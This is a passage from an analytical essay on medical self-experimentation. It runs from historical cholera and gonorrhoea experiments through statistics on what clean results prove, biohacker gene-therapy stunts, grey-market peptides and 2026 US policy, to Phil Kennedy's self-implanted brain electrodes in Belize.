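Pettenkofer's survival was not very surprising either. *Max von Pettenkofer Award* (Nazaroff, 2012) reports 17,000 recorded cases and 8,600 deaths in that year's outbreak in Hamburg. About half of the people ill enough to be counted recovered, so he would have had a fair chance of surviving even a full-blown case.

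A subject may also stay well because the dose was a dud or because he was immune. Paul Hasterlik, a doctor in Vienna, considered both possibilities when he repeated the experiment that winter. He licked a needle dipped in a cholera culture and stayed well. Since the culture was weeks old and might have weakened, he took a larger dose of a fresh one, from a Budapest patient who had died. When that did nothing either, he reasoned that he might be immune, so the institute's servant, Franz Altenburger, swallowed the next dose and had some wind.

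### John Hunter's inoculation

A positive result can mislead too, if the experimenter does not know what is in the dose. In his *Treatise on the Venereal Disease* (1786), the London surgeon John Hunter described a 1767 experiment in which he used a lancet to prick matter from a patient with gonorrhoea into a man's penis. The man developed signs of syphilis, and Hunter concluded that gonorrhoea and syphilis were a single disease. The patient who supplied the matter probably had both. Hunter's reputation helped the mistake persist until the 1830s, when Philippe Ricord showed through a long series of inoculations that the diseases were distinct.

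Hunter did not name the man. Many biographers have assumed that he was writing about himself, while others think he used a patient, and the text doesn't make clear which. The man's identity matters a lot for judging Hunter's ethics, but the inference was equally bad either way. Hunter had no equivalent of Marshall's pure culture or of the clear biopsy Marshall had before drinking it.

### How much risk a clean result leaves open

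After Pettenkofer's experiment, the bacteriologist Friedrich Löffler objected that if more professors had tried it, some would probably have become gravely ill and died. The Viennese pathologist Stricker replied in *Studien zur Cholerafrage* (1893) that nine people, including Hasterlik, had now done it and none had died. But even if the experiment killed one person in ten, there would be about a 39% chance that all nine survived.

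Suppose that a dose kills each person with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one person survives is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* people all survive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a run of survivors becomes hard to believe. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

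This value is the 95% upper bound on the risk. Any higher risk would produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| People, all unharmed | 95% upper bound on the risk | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 9 | 28% | 33% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

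One survivor therefore rules out almost nothing. Stricker's nine survivors were stronger evidence, since a dose that killed half of those who took it would spare all nine only once in 512 tries. But nine survivors were still compatible with a dose that killed one person in four, so Löffler could have been right.

The bound also assumes that the next people will resemble the first. But Stricker's group concluded that vigorous people resisted the bacteria, while weaker people fell ill with vomiting or diarrhoea. The subject of the eighth experiment could keep nothing down, and Stricker stopped the series.

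The calculation uses only the number of people tested, and experimenters usually know more than that. Halassy, for example, could point to years of use of a measles vaccine strain in other people. Such evidence can justify a much lower estimate of risk, but her confidence then rested far more on the earlier recipients than on her own survival.

### Many doses in one body

The numbers in the table refer to people, not doses, so a researcher who has injected himself twenty times without harm would be wrong to look up twenty and report a risk of at most 14%.

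Suppose that one person in ten has an undetected sensitivity that makes the first dose fatal, and that the other nine can take any number of doses safely. A researcher who experiments on himself has a 90% chance of surviving whether he takes one dose or twenty, because his survival depends only on whether he has the sensitivity. He learns nothing more about other people's risk from the nineteen doses after the first. If twenty different people took one dose each, the chance that all would survive is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so their survival would be real evidence against a danger of this kind.

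People's risks rarely divide so neatly, and repeated dosing teaches the experimenter something about his own body, including whether harm builds up. But all his doses together still count as roughly one observation for predicting the effect on someone else. The same is true of the experiments of a Dr Wall, who swallowed cholera bacteria four times during the Budapest epidemic, and the American microbiologist William Halford, who injected himself with his own experimental herpes vaccine.

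### The subject who knows what he took

Marshall was right to distrust his feeling of fullness. People often feel better or worse after taking something inert because they expect to. Many symptoms also come and go, so someone who tries a remedy when he feels at his worst will often get better no matter what he takes. A patient whose insomnia improves after a week on a new supplement can't tell whether the cause was the supplement, his expectations, or the normal course of the insomnia.

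Bias is a serious problem in self-experiments because the person who hopes the treatment works also knows when he took it and scores the result. He can honestly decide that a bad night "didn't count", or stop the experiment after a good week. *Self-tracking the microbiome* (Gimbert and Lapointe, 2015) lists the lack of blinding and randomisation among the main objections to such research, along with the experimenter's motives. A biopsy or blood test removes much of the guesswork about symptoms, but the experimenter still chooses which tests to run and which to report.

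Defenders of self-tracking reply that it is cheap and fast and lets people study questions that no company would fund. These are good reasons to use it to find ideas. Gimbert and Lapointe suggest that it can also test hypotheses, because someone who tracks the hundreds of microbial species in his own gut could collect enough data to reach high statistical significance. He could, but the hypotheses would be about his own gut. A thousand measurements of one person, like twenty doses given to one person, cannot show whether a result holds for other people.

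### Trials designed for one person

When the only question is what works for a particular patient, that patient is the right sample. Doctors can answer it with an n-of-1 trial, which *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes as a randomised crossover trial in a single patient.

Someone with restless legs, for example, may want to know whether a drug helps. A pharmacist prepares identical-looking capsules, some with the drug and some without. The patient takes one kind for two weeks, stops for long enough to let the drug leave the body, and then takes the other kind for two weeks. A coin toss decides the order. The patient scores the symptoms every day, and neither patient nor doctor knows which capsules are which. They repeat the cycle, perhaps five times, and the pharmacist reveals the order only at the end.

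A patient can take a drug and a placebo in five pairs of periods, with the order randomized within each pair. If the drug does nothing, it has an even chance of doing better than the placebo in each pair, so the chance that it does better in all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Repeated tests on one patient count as evidence here because the claim is only about that patient. The random order guards against mistaking an improvement that was already under way for an effect of the drug, and the disguised capsules keep the patient's expectations from favoring the drug. A self-experimenter can run such a trial as long as someone else keeps the record of which capsules contain the drug.

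The method needs a condition that stays fairly stable and a treatment whose effects wear off. Unwin and colleagues mention its use for stubborn high blood pressure, with readings taken at home, and for itching or fatigue in kidney patients. It works poorly for treatments that take a long time to clear or whose benefits build up slowly. That excludes many of the most dramatic self-experiments. Marshall could not return his immune system to its state before the infection, and Halassy could not restore her tumour to test a placebo. Gene therapies meant to be permanent are unsuitable for the same reason.

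A single n-of-1 trial also cannot detect a rare harm, however many times the patient crosses over. Researchers can pool several such trials to estimate the average effect and how much it varies between patients, but they are then studying a group.

### What is missing from the historical record

Collections of past self-experiments only partly solve the problem of small numbers. Weisse's survey found eight deaths in 465 cases, a death rate of 1.7%. A standard calculation that allows for chance puts the plausible range at about 0.7% to 3.4%, but it assumes that the 465 cases are a fair sample of all self-experiments.

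Recorded self-experiments are almost certainly not representative. Historians find them mainly because somebody wrote them up, and researchers are more likely to write up a success. Histories also record famous deaths such as Lazear's. A doctor who swallowed something, felt ill for a week and learned nothing probably never published, and a death in an obscure laboratory may have been recorded as an ordinary illness.

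Suppose the survey missed 1,000 experiments. If nobody died in them, the true death rate is 8 in 1,465, or 0.5%. If 50 people died, it is 58 in 1,465, or 4%. We can't tell from the survey which rate is closer to the truth.

The average also combines experiments with very different risks. The early infection experiments that Brabin and Brabin list had a death rate of 14%, while many of the other self-experiments were far milder. Somebody planning to test a new drug on himself learns little from an average that includes both plague and anaesthetic experiments.

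The same selection makes self-experimentation look like a better way of making discoveries than it is. Marshall says if nothing had happened after he drank the culture, he would probably have concluded he was wrong and gone into private practice. In that case, few people outside Fremantle would have heard of the experiment.

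## How biohackers work outside the rules

Biohackers do biological experiments outside universities and companies, sometimes on their own bodies. Unlike Marshall, who worked at a hospital and had his head of department take the biopsies, they usually have no institution to check their results or require a committee's approval. US research rules don't cover much of their work. Some inject themselves with what they have made. Others publish recipes, take their work to places with looser rules, or buy drugs that sellers pass off as laboratory chemicals.

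### Injecting oneself

In October 2017 Jo Zayner, then known as Josiah, injected their own arm with DNA while drinking Scotch on a live stream from a synthetic biology conference in California. The DNA carried instructions for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to disable the gene for the protein myostatin. Animals without that gene grow unusually large muscles. Zayner has a doctorate in biochemistry and biophysics and runs The ODIN, a company that sells genetic-engineering kits to amateurs.

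Zayner conceded during the live stream that the injection was unlikely to work. Zayner told Zhang (2018), in *A Biohacker Regrets Publicly Injecting Himself With CRISPR*, that the aim had been to provoke the regulators and ethicists in the industry into thinking about what was holding the technology back, never to build bigger muscles.

No ethics committee had a say because Zayner had no grant and didn't work for a university. The FDA's rule on investigational drugs does not exempt people who dose themselves, but the agency mostly enforces its drug rules against suppliers, and someone who makes a single dose for himself isn't supplying anyone else. MIT Technology Review's *Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy* (2017) reports that biohackers argue no law stops them from taking such substances.

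Biohackers' legal position is weaker when one person supplies another. On 21 November 2017 the FDA warned consumers about do-it-yourself gene therapy kits and said that selling them "is against the law". It named no company, though Zayner assumed the warning was a response to the injection. A month earlier, The ODIN had begun selling the myostatin DNA for $20, with a notice on its website that the product was "not injectable or meant for direct human use". A buyer would have had to make more of the DNA, purify it and get it into the body, which is beyond most people's skills. Zayner argued that the sale was legal because a seller cannot control what customers do, but told MIT Technology Review that it would not be a problem if people used the DNA.

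Ascendance Biomedical went further and supplied a finished treatment. In October 2017 Tristan Roberts, who had HIV, injected himself on Facebook Live with the company's gene therapy, which he hoped would make his body produce antibodies against the virus. Aaron Traywick, the company's chief executive, had not filed the application that the FDA requires before anyone tests a new drug on people. He said he did not need to because Ascendance had not charged Roberts and had provided the therapy only for research. This argument is poor because the rule applies to anyone who gives a drug to a human subject in an experiment, whether or not they charge for it. Pointing out that Roberts injected himself would also have been a weak defense, because Ascendance had made the dose for him to inject.

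In February 2018 Traywick dropped his trousers on stage at a biohacking conference and injected himself with an untested herpes treatment. The company soon collapsed. Traywick was not paying the biohackers who had created the treatment, and when they revolted, he locked himself in a laboratory. He drowned in a flotation tank in Washington that April. His death was unrelated to the injection.

Zayner had watched the herpes injection online and felt partly to blame for it. Biohackers were now trying to outdo one another for publicity, Zayner told Zhang, and "somebody is going to end up hurt eventually". In a Facebook statement quoted by IFLScience, Zayner apologised for Zayner's own public injection, which might have made people think that Zayner did such things on a whim, but did not oppose self-experimentation as such. "I regret the outcome, but I don't regret doing the experiment," Zayner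 said in Xconomy's *No Self-Editing*, while promising to suspend CRISPR experiments on people.

A public self-experiment can put pressure on people who never agreed to anything, much as the "Death Battalion" did at Medicinalco. The audience is far larger, though, and the experimenter knows none of them. Zayner expected to reach a small community of biohackers but gained a large following who took even jokes about laboratory technique as advice. Biohackers' codes of conduct are voluntary and gave nobody the power to stop Traywick.

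### Publishing the recipe

Publishing instructions carries less legal risk than supplying a product. In the spring of 2020, the geneticist Preston Estep and other scientists, many of them in the Boston area, formed the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, or RaDVaC. They designed a COVID-19 vaccine that people could spray into their own noses. It consisted of short synthetic pieces of the virus's proteins, packaged in chitosan, a material made from shellfish shells. Members took the vaccine, as did the Harvard geneticist George Church, and in July the group published the recipe for anyone to use.

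RaDVaC did not ask the FDA or an ethics committee for approval. Estep reasoned that the FDA had no authority because each person mixed and took their own dose and nobody paid. Publishing the recipe was probably the legally safest part of the project, since a document is not a drug and American law strongly protects publication.

Later that year, Christi Guerrini, Jacob Sherkow, Michelle Meyer and a colleague examined such projects in the *Science* article *Self-experimentation, ethics, and regulation of vaccines*. They thought many self-experimenters wrongly believed the law exempted them. The FDA can regulate a vaccine even if it isn't sold, and a study may need an ethics committee's approval even if the researchers are its only subjects. On this reading, publishing the recipe is lawful, but handing out the ingredients may not be.

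Selling doses is clearly illegal. Johnny Stine, who ran a small biotechnology company near Seattle, injected paying customers with his own COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. Federal prosecutors charged him, and he pleaded guilty in 2021. Zayner also claimed to have made a vaccine at home in 2020, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *At-home biohacking using CRISPR to edit DNA?* (2023).

A recipe is more useful scientifically than a stunt because many people can follow the same protocol. But RaDVaC had no comparison group, and no controlled trial established whether its vaccine protected anyone. Scientists who worried enough about the virus to make their own vaccine were probably also avoiding crowds, so their staying well would be weak evidence that it worked.

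### Moving to a special zone

Developers can also run a trial abroad, as William Halford did with his herpes vaccine. The FDA does not require an application for a trial that takes place entirely outside the US, and an American who flies out for an injection does not break any US rule by getting it.

Several companies have gone to Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. Honduras Próspera Inc., a Delaware company, set it up in 2017 under a law that let such zones write most of their own rules. One of its tenants makes implants, and another offers stem-cell treatments. Minicircle, a Texas company, chose Próspera for trials of a gene therapy that makes the body produce follistatin, a protein that counteracts myostatin. The company hopes the therapy will increase muscle, reduce fat and slow ageing.

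Minicircle's founder, Mac Davis, looked around the world for a place with lighter rules because clinical trials in the United States can cost more than a start-up can afford. The company gave this explanation in a lawsuit it filed against Honduras Próspera in August (Minicircle, 2026). By the complaint's estimates, a new drug takes more than ten years to get from its first trial in people to approval and costs between $985 million and $2.6 billion.

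The complaint also describes how the zone regulates its tenants. Residents must carry liability insurance, and Minicircle believes that only one insurer, a subsidiary of the zone's operator, has ever issued the policies. Businesses can propose their own regulations. A banker named Sean Pawley wrote a set for his bank, and the zone's council approved them in January 2022. Honduras Próspera, which profits from attracting businesses to the zone, appoints four of the council's seven members, and the zone's chief executive, who presides over the council, used to be one of the company's lawyers.

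Minicircle is suing over money it deposited in Pawley's bank, alleging that Honduras Próspera knowingly gave false assurances that it was enforcing the banking rules. This is only Minicircle's account, and the case concerns a bank rather than a medical trial. But Minicircle, which wanted light rules for its own product, wanted strict ones for the bank that held its money. Minicircle's patients are in the same position as the bank's depositors, since they too depend on a company's assurances about something they cannot check.

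The zone's legal basis is also in doubt because Honduras's Supreme Court struck down the law behind the zones in September 2024 (Reuters, *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional*, 2024). Minicircle argues that the ruling applies retroactively, so that Próspera never legally existed. Próspera ZEDE, the zone's administration, maintains that the ruling does not affect it, partly because a trade treaty guarantees its legal framework for 50 years.

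Próspera was still operating in 2026. Its investors are pursuing a $10.8 billion claim against Honduras for repealing the law that allowed such zones. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that in March, under its new president, the country rejoined the World Bank's system for settling such disputes. In July, the zone announced that the supplier Merck Life Science intended to help it develop a biotechnology hub, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026). A patient harmed there could still find it hard to know which country's courts, or whose rules, applied.

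### Going to Montana

Americans may soon be able to buy experimental treatments without leaving the country. The federal Right to Try Act lets terminally ill patients who have exhausted the approved options take drugs that have passed only the first phase of trials (White, 2025, *Morals in medicine*). Montana has gone much further. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2025), a 2023 state law opened access to patients regardless of their medical condition, and a second law, which the governor signed in May 2025, created licences for clinics to provide the treatments.

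The state health department's rules for these clinics took effect on 25 July 2026. Montana DPHHS's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires each clinic to have a review board of at least five people, including a doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who understands clinical outcomes data. The board must approve each treatment protocol before the clinic can use it, and its members may have no financial, personal or employment interest in the clinic. A law meant to widen access has led to prior review that is, on paper, more independent than review by many hospitals' own boards, although the clinic still chooses which board to contract with.

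Clinics must report serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital admissions during or after treatment, to the state within five days. Each year the board must publish totals for treatments, outcomes and serious adverse events. Patients sign an agreement that reproduces the section of state law headed "Immunity From Suit".

The board's main weakness is that it may have little evidence to work with. Hamzelou (2026) reports in *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* that a company can pay $12,500 to apply with a drug that has been through preliminary testing, sometimes in as few as ten healthy people. If all ten were unharmed, the 95% upper bound on the risk of harm would still be 26%. Testing a drug in ten healthy people also doesn't show whether it works, yet the company can set its own price.

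Federal law limits how far Montana can go, because the federal exemption covers only the terminally ill. A company that sells an unapproved drug to a healthier customer so seems to depend on the FDA not objecting. Hamzelou expected the first clinic to open around the end of 2026.

### Selling "for research use only"

Thousands of Americans already take BPC-157, an experimental drug, without making it themselves or travelling to get it. BPC-157 is a peptide, a short chain of the building blocks that make up proteins. Insulin and the new weight-loss drugs are also peptides, but regulators approved those after trials. Users hope that BPC-157 will heal injured muscles and tendons, and they often combine it with another peptide, TB-500, in a mixture called the Wolverine stack.

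Nearly all of them buy it online from vendors who label it "for research use only". Perrone (2026) explains in *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* that the FDA does not regulate research chemicals, so sellers use the label to avoid the rules on drugs. Under US law, whether a substance counts as a drug depends largely on its intended use, and the label lets sellers deny the obvious intention that people will take it. The ODIN's notice about its DNA worked in much the same way.

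The FDA can disregard the label if a seller's marketing shows that people are meant to inject the product, but it may struggle to find the seller. Dylan Meetze, a weightlifter, bought BPC-157 from a vendor called Researchem. For *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them*, Maxmen (2026) tried to reach a company of that name at its listed address in Oregon. The address was a shared office, and the receptionist said that Researchem was not registered there.

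Buyers often cannot tell what they are injecting. *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof* (Gounder, 2026) describes a $90 vial, labelled as an experimental weight-loss peptide, that a CBS reporter bought at a Brooklyn corner shop. University of Iowa scientists found filler and 13 bacterial colonies in it, but no peptide. Of about 6,400 samples that buyers and sellers sent to a testing laboratory, more than a third had a dose more than 10% above or below the label. Customers who pay for tests are probably more careful than most, so the market as a whole may be worse.

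### The 2026 vote and what followed

The safer alternative, in principle, is a compounding pharmacy, which mixes medicines for individual patients. These pharmacies may use only certain ingredients. In 2023 the FDA listed more than a dozen peptides, including BPC-157, as substances they should not use, citing risks of allergic reactions, kidney damage and tumour growth.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, wanted to reverse this. He calls himself a "big fan" of peptides and has described taking BPC-157 for a muscle injury, but one person's recovery doesn't show that the drug caused it.

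Stone (2026) reports in *FDA scientists flag concerns with peptides, the trendy molecules RFK Jr. supports* that reviews published by the FDA's scientists in June 2026 found no good evidence that the peptides were effective or safe. The agency's outside advisers met on 23 and 24 July to consider seven of the peptides and backed six. The vote for BPC-157 was 8 to 6 with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (2026). Weeks before the meeting, the agency had named eight new members to the committee, six of whom had ties to the wellness industry. Kennedy's department defends the appointments.

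The vote did not bind the FDA, which has not yet issued a rule allowing the peptides. Perrone reports that Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), first wanted the FDA to add them formally to the list of permitted ingredients, but the agency's staff would not support a regulation that treated them as safe. On 28 October, HHS instead announced that it did not intend to enforce the existing rules against pharmacies or doctors who compounded the six peptides (*Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances*, 2026).

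The peptides remain unapproved, and compounding them is still technically against the rules. The policy covers only small pharmacies that fill prescriptions for individual patients, and they must use traceable ingredients and report serious side effects. It has no end date (NCPA, *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides*, 2026), though HHS may reconsider if a safety problem emerges. Steinzor's *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (2026) reports that the Partnership for Safe Medicines has petitioned the FDA to disregard the committee's vote, and that the advisers are due to consider five more peptides in February.

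Supporters of dispensing these peptides through pharmacies argue that people will inject them anyway and are better off getting them from a pharmacist. Will Douglas makes this case well in *People are injecting 'research use only' peptides from random websites* (Douglas, 2026). He owns a Texas pharmacy that now dispenses the peptides, and he discloses his financial interest. Several of his suppliers carried ingredients from a factory in Hangzhou, and most switched after an FDA inspector found that the factory could not show its water was suitable. Someone who orders a vial from an anonymous website would never hear about such a problem.

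The new policy's safeguards still have gaps. Gounder notes that the policy requires tests of the raw powder but adds none for the finished injection. In 2012 a Massachusetts compounding pharmacy shipped contaminated steroid injections that sickened 753 people and killed 64. The policy also sets no deadline for reporting serious side effects, while Montana's clinics must report them within five days.

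Letting pharmacies make popular peptides may not replace much of the grey market. Joshua Fritzler, who runs two compounding pharmacies in Florida, told NPR that only the smaller one qualifies. He doubts that all the eligible pharmacies in the country could together meet demand (*Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*, 2026).

### What users report and what it proves

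The evidence that BPC-157 helps people is very thin. Mice seem to heal faster with it, but a 2026 systematic review of its use for injuries found only three human studies, with 30 people in total, and rated the evidence very low. The FDA's reviewers found no evidence that it treats ulcerative colitis, the use they had been asked to consider.

Many users describe serious harm. After three days of spraying BPC-157 up his nose, Meetze felt as if he were underwater. He stopped, but his fatigue and anxiety lasted for months, and his eyes and muscles twitched. Others have complained online of migraines, panic attacks, blurred vision and burning skin. *Gym rat or lab rat?* (Gallagher, 2026) quotes a UCLA biochemistry student who injected the Wolverine stack for a hip injury: "You are the guinea pig in this situation". He came to think that the drugs had endangered his mental stability and closest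 relationships, and wished he had asked a medical expert first.

None of these accounts proves that a peptide caused the harm. Suppose that 100,000 people take BPC-157 in a year and that 2% of them would develop lasting anxiety that year without it. About 2,000 users would become anxious after starting the drug even if it were harmless, and many would blame it. If the drug caused anxiety in another 1%, there would be 3,000 cases. Nobody could tell from online complaints whether there were 2,000 cases or 3,000, because nobody knows how many people take the drug or what proportion of those who fall ill report it. A randomised trial could detect a difference of that size, but it would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so.

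Health records cannot supply the missing data. Maxmen cites an analysis of millions of records in which just over 1,000 people had told a doctor since 2020 that they used BPC-157. Even a severe illness may go unexplained. In 2025 two women needed ventilators after injections that included peptides at an anti-ageing festival in Las Vegas. Nevada's pharmacy board tried to obtain the product for testing but failed, so it never found out why they fell ill.

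An absence of recorded harm is equally weak evidence of safety. FDA reviewers counted about 80 people who had received BPC-157 in all human studies. If a side effect affects one user in a hundred, there is a 45% chance that it would not appear in a group of that size. To detect it, researchers would also have to look for it and follow their subjects for long enough, which matters a great deal if the concern is tumour growth.

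HHS defended its policy partly by arguing that nobody had seen the harms that worried the FDA's scientists. On KPV, it wrote that their conclusion "reflects an absence of information rather than an observed signal". That is true, but missing information is a reason to study the drug before selling it. Ordinary drug law puts the burden of proof on the seller because the seller can pay for a trial, which a customer with an unexplained twitch cannot do.

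### The biohackers' own case

Biohackers have serious arguments for working this way, most obviously cost. Zayner complained to Zhang that scientists announce cures that the public may not get for 10, 20 or even 40 years. A volunteer with a recipe spends almost nothing and can start this week, which is a strong reason to go ahead for someone who will die before a trial ends. However, much of the money in a trial pays for comparison groups and long follow-up, which peptide users lack. By skipping the trial, they get the drug sooner but don't learn whether it works.

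Some biohackers also say they work on problems that companies and public funders neglect, such as longevity and body augmentation. Kennedy has made a similar argument about treatments that the drug industry cannot patent, though Maxmen points out that peptides are heavily patented. The claim of neglect did not fit Ascendance, which chose to work on HIV and herpes. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health were already studying the antibody that Roberts hoped to produce, and Zayner found it strange that Traywick had avoided professional scientists.

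Zayner kept selling kits, arguing that people would find the materials anyway and that driving them underground would leave them less informed, since customers who buy openly can ask questions. The ODIN discouraged customers from injecting its products, but Zayner admitted that injecting on camera had undercut this advice. The pharmacists make the same argument about peptides, with the advantage that they can check what is in the vial.

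The strongest of these arguments is that people should control their own bodies, and it doesn't depend on whether the experiment succeeds. Zayner asked whether CRISPR was really more dangerous than smoking, which governments allow. In Xconomy's *No Self-Editing* (2018), Zayner guessed that a tattoo was more likely to give someone hepatitis than CRISPR was to harm them. Kennedy holds that anyone who wants to take an experimental drug should be able to. If the risk really falls only on the user, it is hard to see why the state should punish them, and the United States rarely does.

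But Zayner knew what was in the syringe, while Meetze relied on a podcast and an untraceable vendor, and the product's label said not to take it. A right to take risks with one's own body protects a buyer's choice to inject BPC-157, but it doesn't entitle anyone to sell him a vial of filler and bacteria under that name.

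## Experiments on one's own brain

Zayner's case for freedom over one's own body assumes that people who take a risk can go on judging it, which is usually true. Marshall felt wretched after drinking his bacteria, but he could still think clearly about whether to continue. People who experiment on their own brains risk impairing the organ they need to notice trouble, keep notes and decide when to stop. They would soon notice a weak arm, but they may feel fine when their judgment is impaired. Mind-altering drugs cause the same difficulty, but most wear off within hours, while an electrode can stay in for life.

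### Phil Kennedy's patients

Phil Kennedy, an Irish-born neurologist who works near Atlanta, spent decades on brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals from the brain to a machine. Ordinary wire electrodes tend to lose their signal as the brain shifts around them and scar tissue forms. Kennedy's electrode was a glass cone 1.5 millimetres long, holding fine gold wires and substances that encourage nerve growth. Nearby nerve cells grow branches into the cone, which anchor it. In 1996 the FDA let his company, Neural Signals, test it on people who could no longer move or speak.

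*Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that Kennedy's first patient was a woman in the late stages of ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. She learned to move a cursor up and down, and the implant worked for 76 days, until shortly before her death. Kennedy became famous for his work with Johnny Ray, a drywall contractor whom a stroke had left almost completely paralysed. *The Neurologist Who Hacked His Brain And Almost Lost His Mind*, a Wired article by Daniel Engber reposted on Packet Storm, describes how Ray spelled out words at about three characters a minute. Two more implants achieved little, because one patient's scalp did not heal over the device and the other's disease progressed too fast.

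Kennedy then turned to speech. In 2004 he implanted electrodes in Erik Ramsey, a young man who was locked in, meaning conscious but almost unable to move. Ramsey learned to steer a speech synthesiser with his brain signals. *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* reports that his success rate in a task with three vowels rose from 45% to 70% with practice. But when Ramsey was asked to say a word in his head, there was no way to check that he had. Kennedy needed someone who could say a word aloud and then silently, so he could match the brain signals to known sounds.

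He hoped to find a volunteer in the early stages of ALS. Before he did, the FDA withdrew its permission and asked him to show that the implants were safe and sterile. Accounts differ on why he couldn't. Packet Storm reports that he lacked the money for the work, while Proto reports that a supplier would not release the information he needed. His grants had also lapsed, and the surgeon who had worked with him had died. "I didn't want it to die on the vine," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *extremes of self experimentation with brain electrodes* (2015).

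### The operation in Belize

In June 2014 Kennedy, then 66 and healthy, flew to Belize, where the FDA has no authority. He hired Joel Cervantes, a neurosurgeon who ran a clinic for medical tourists with a local businessman, Paul Powton. The operation took eleven and a half hours. Kennedy's blood pressure spiked and his brain swelled. When Cervantes held up his own glasses and asked what they were called, Kennedy could only stammer. Two days later he had a seizure, and when he tried to write a message, he produced random letters.

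The Nuremberg Code lets a subject stop an experiment at any time, but for several days Kennedy could not use that right because he could neither speak nor write a sentence. "I thought we had damaged him for life," Powton said. He rang Kennedy's fiancée, who said that she had tried to stop Kennedy and he wouldn't listen. Nobody came from the United States to take over Kennedy's care, so the decisions fell to a surgeon and a clinic manager whom he was paying and who knew much less about the electrodes than he did.

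The swelling went down and his speech came back, though for a while he might call a pencil a pen. Cervantes let him go home when he seemed about halfway back to normal, and within days he was seeing patients at his clinic again. He may have been fit to do so, but someone recovering from brain swelling is a poor judge of that, and his patients could have been harmed if he was wrong.

He went back in October for a second operation to put a power coil and radio transmitters under his scalp. There was room to connect only three of the eight pairs of electrode wires. From late November he saw patients by day and recorded himself in the evenings, speaking sounds and phrases such as "The joy of a job makes a boy say wow", first aloud and then in his head. He marked the timing by pressing a button with his left hand, because using his right hand would have added signals to the side of the brain he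 was recording from. In his notes he called himself "Subject PK".

Kennedy had to stop after seven weeks because his scalp had never closed over the bulky electronics. One of his patients had lost an implant to the same problem years earlier. On 13 January 2015, 88 days after the second operation, a surgeon in Georgia removed the electronics but left the glass cones in his brain permanently. Kennedy can no longer lift his left eyebrow. *This Atlanta Neuroscientist Traveled to Belize and Cut Into His Own Brain* (Chapman 2016) describes a whiteboard in Kennedy's office that lists seven research goals, with ticks beside three.

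Reports of the cost range from $25,000 to $94,000, partly because they cover different expenses. MIT Technology Review put the implantation at $25,000, and Packet Storm puts it at $30,000. Chapman and Proto both report that Kennedy spent $60,000 of his own money in all. Business Insider's *This man flew to Belize and paid $94,000* links that amount to the implant in its headline, but its text gives $94,000 as the price of the removal, which Packet Storm says Kennedy's ordinary health insurance would cover. The $60,000 figure is therefore the best guide to what the experiment cost him.

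Kennedy did go through some review. He told The Irish Times' *Father of the Cyborgs* that he went through the approval process in Belize, and *Slow Firing Single Units Are Essential for Optimal Decoding of Silent Speech* (Ganesh, Cervantes and Kennedy, 2022) names a Belize Committee on Human Experimentation that approved the surgery. The paper also lists approval by a committee of Neural Signals, but this was not external review, because Kennedy owns 98% of the company. It calls this committee an "IACUC", the usual abbreviation for a body that oversees research on animals. It also describes the electrodes as FDA approved, citing the 1996 permission for trials in patients, which the agency had since withdrawn.

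### What the recordings added

Kennedy's electrodes picked up 23 nerve cells. Ganesh and colleagues trained software to tell from their firing which speech sound he was saying in his head, and it was right 96.4% of the time. When they left out the five fastest-firing cells, accuracy fell to 64.3%. When they instead left out nine slow-firing cells, which researchers in this field seldom analyse, it fell to 80%. They found the same pattern in Ramsey's old recordings, though the software's accuracy with all his cells was only 50.7%, perhaps because his electrodes lay outside the area that moves the mouth. They concluded that a speech device should use the slow-firing cells as well.

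The headline figure should be treated with caution, partly because it comes from a session that lasted 4.5 seconds. The team tried four ways of dividing the recordings, five ways of checking the software and every type of classifier in a standard toolbox, then favoured the combinations that scored best. Picking the best of many attempts makes accuracy look higher than it would be on new recordings, and the paper reports no test on new recordings. According to the funding statement, Neural Signals paid for the study but had no part in its design, data collection or writing. This is hard to reconcile with the role of Kennedy, who owned the company, built the electrodes, collected the data and wrote the paper.

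Kennedy rejects the idea that experimenting on himself made the data unreliable. "Where is the evidence supporting that contention?" he asked Chapman, adding that journals would turn down poorly executed work. But referees can check only the analysis, not what Kennedy was silently saying, and he was the only witness and had staked his career on the answer. Research on silent speech always depends on the subject's word, though, and Kennedy could at least report on his far more fully than Ramsey could.

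Edward Chang, a leading researcher on speech implants, called the recordings "a very precious set of data". They were unusual because they came from single cells in a healthy speaker, and a review committee would probably have refused to let a healthy person undergo this surgery. But the comparison Kennedy wanted, between spoken and silent words, didn't require a healthy speaker, because some people paralysed by spinal cord injuries can still talk. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, describes two such volunteers with implants in several areas of the brain. Software decoded their silent words in real time, with 79% accuracy for one and 25% for the other. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied silent speech in the motor cortex, the region Kennedy had targeted, in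 people with paralysis.

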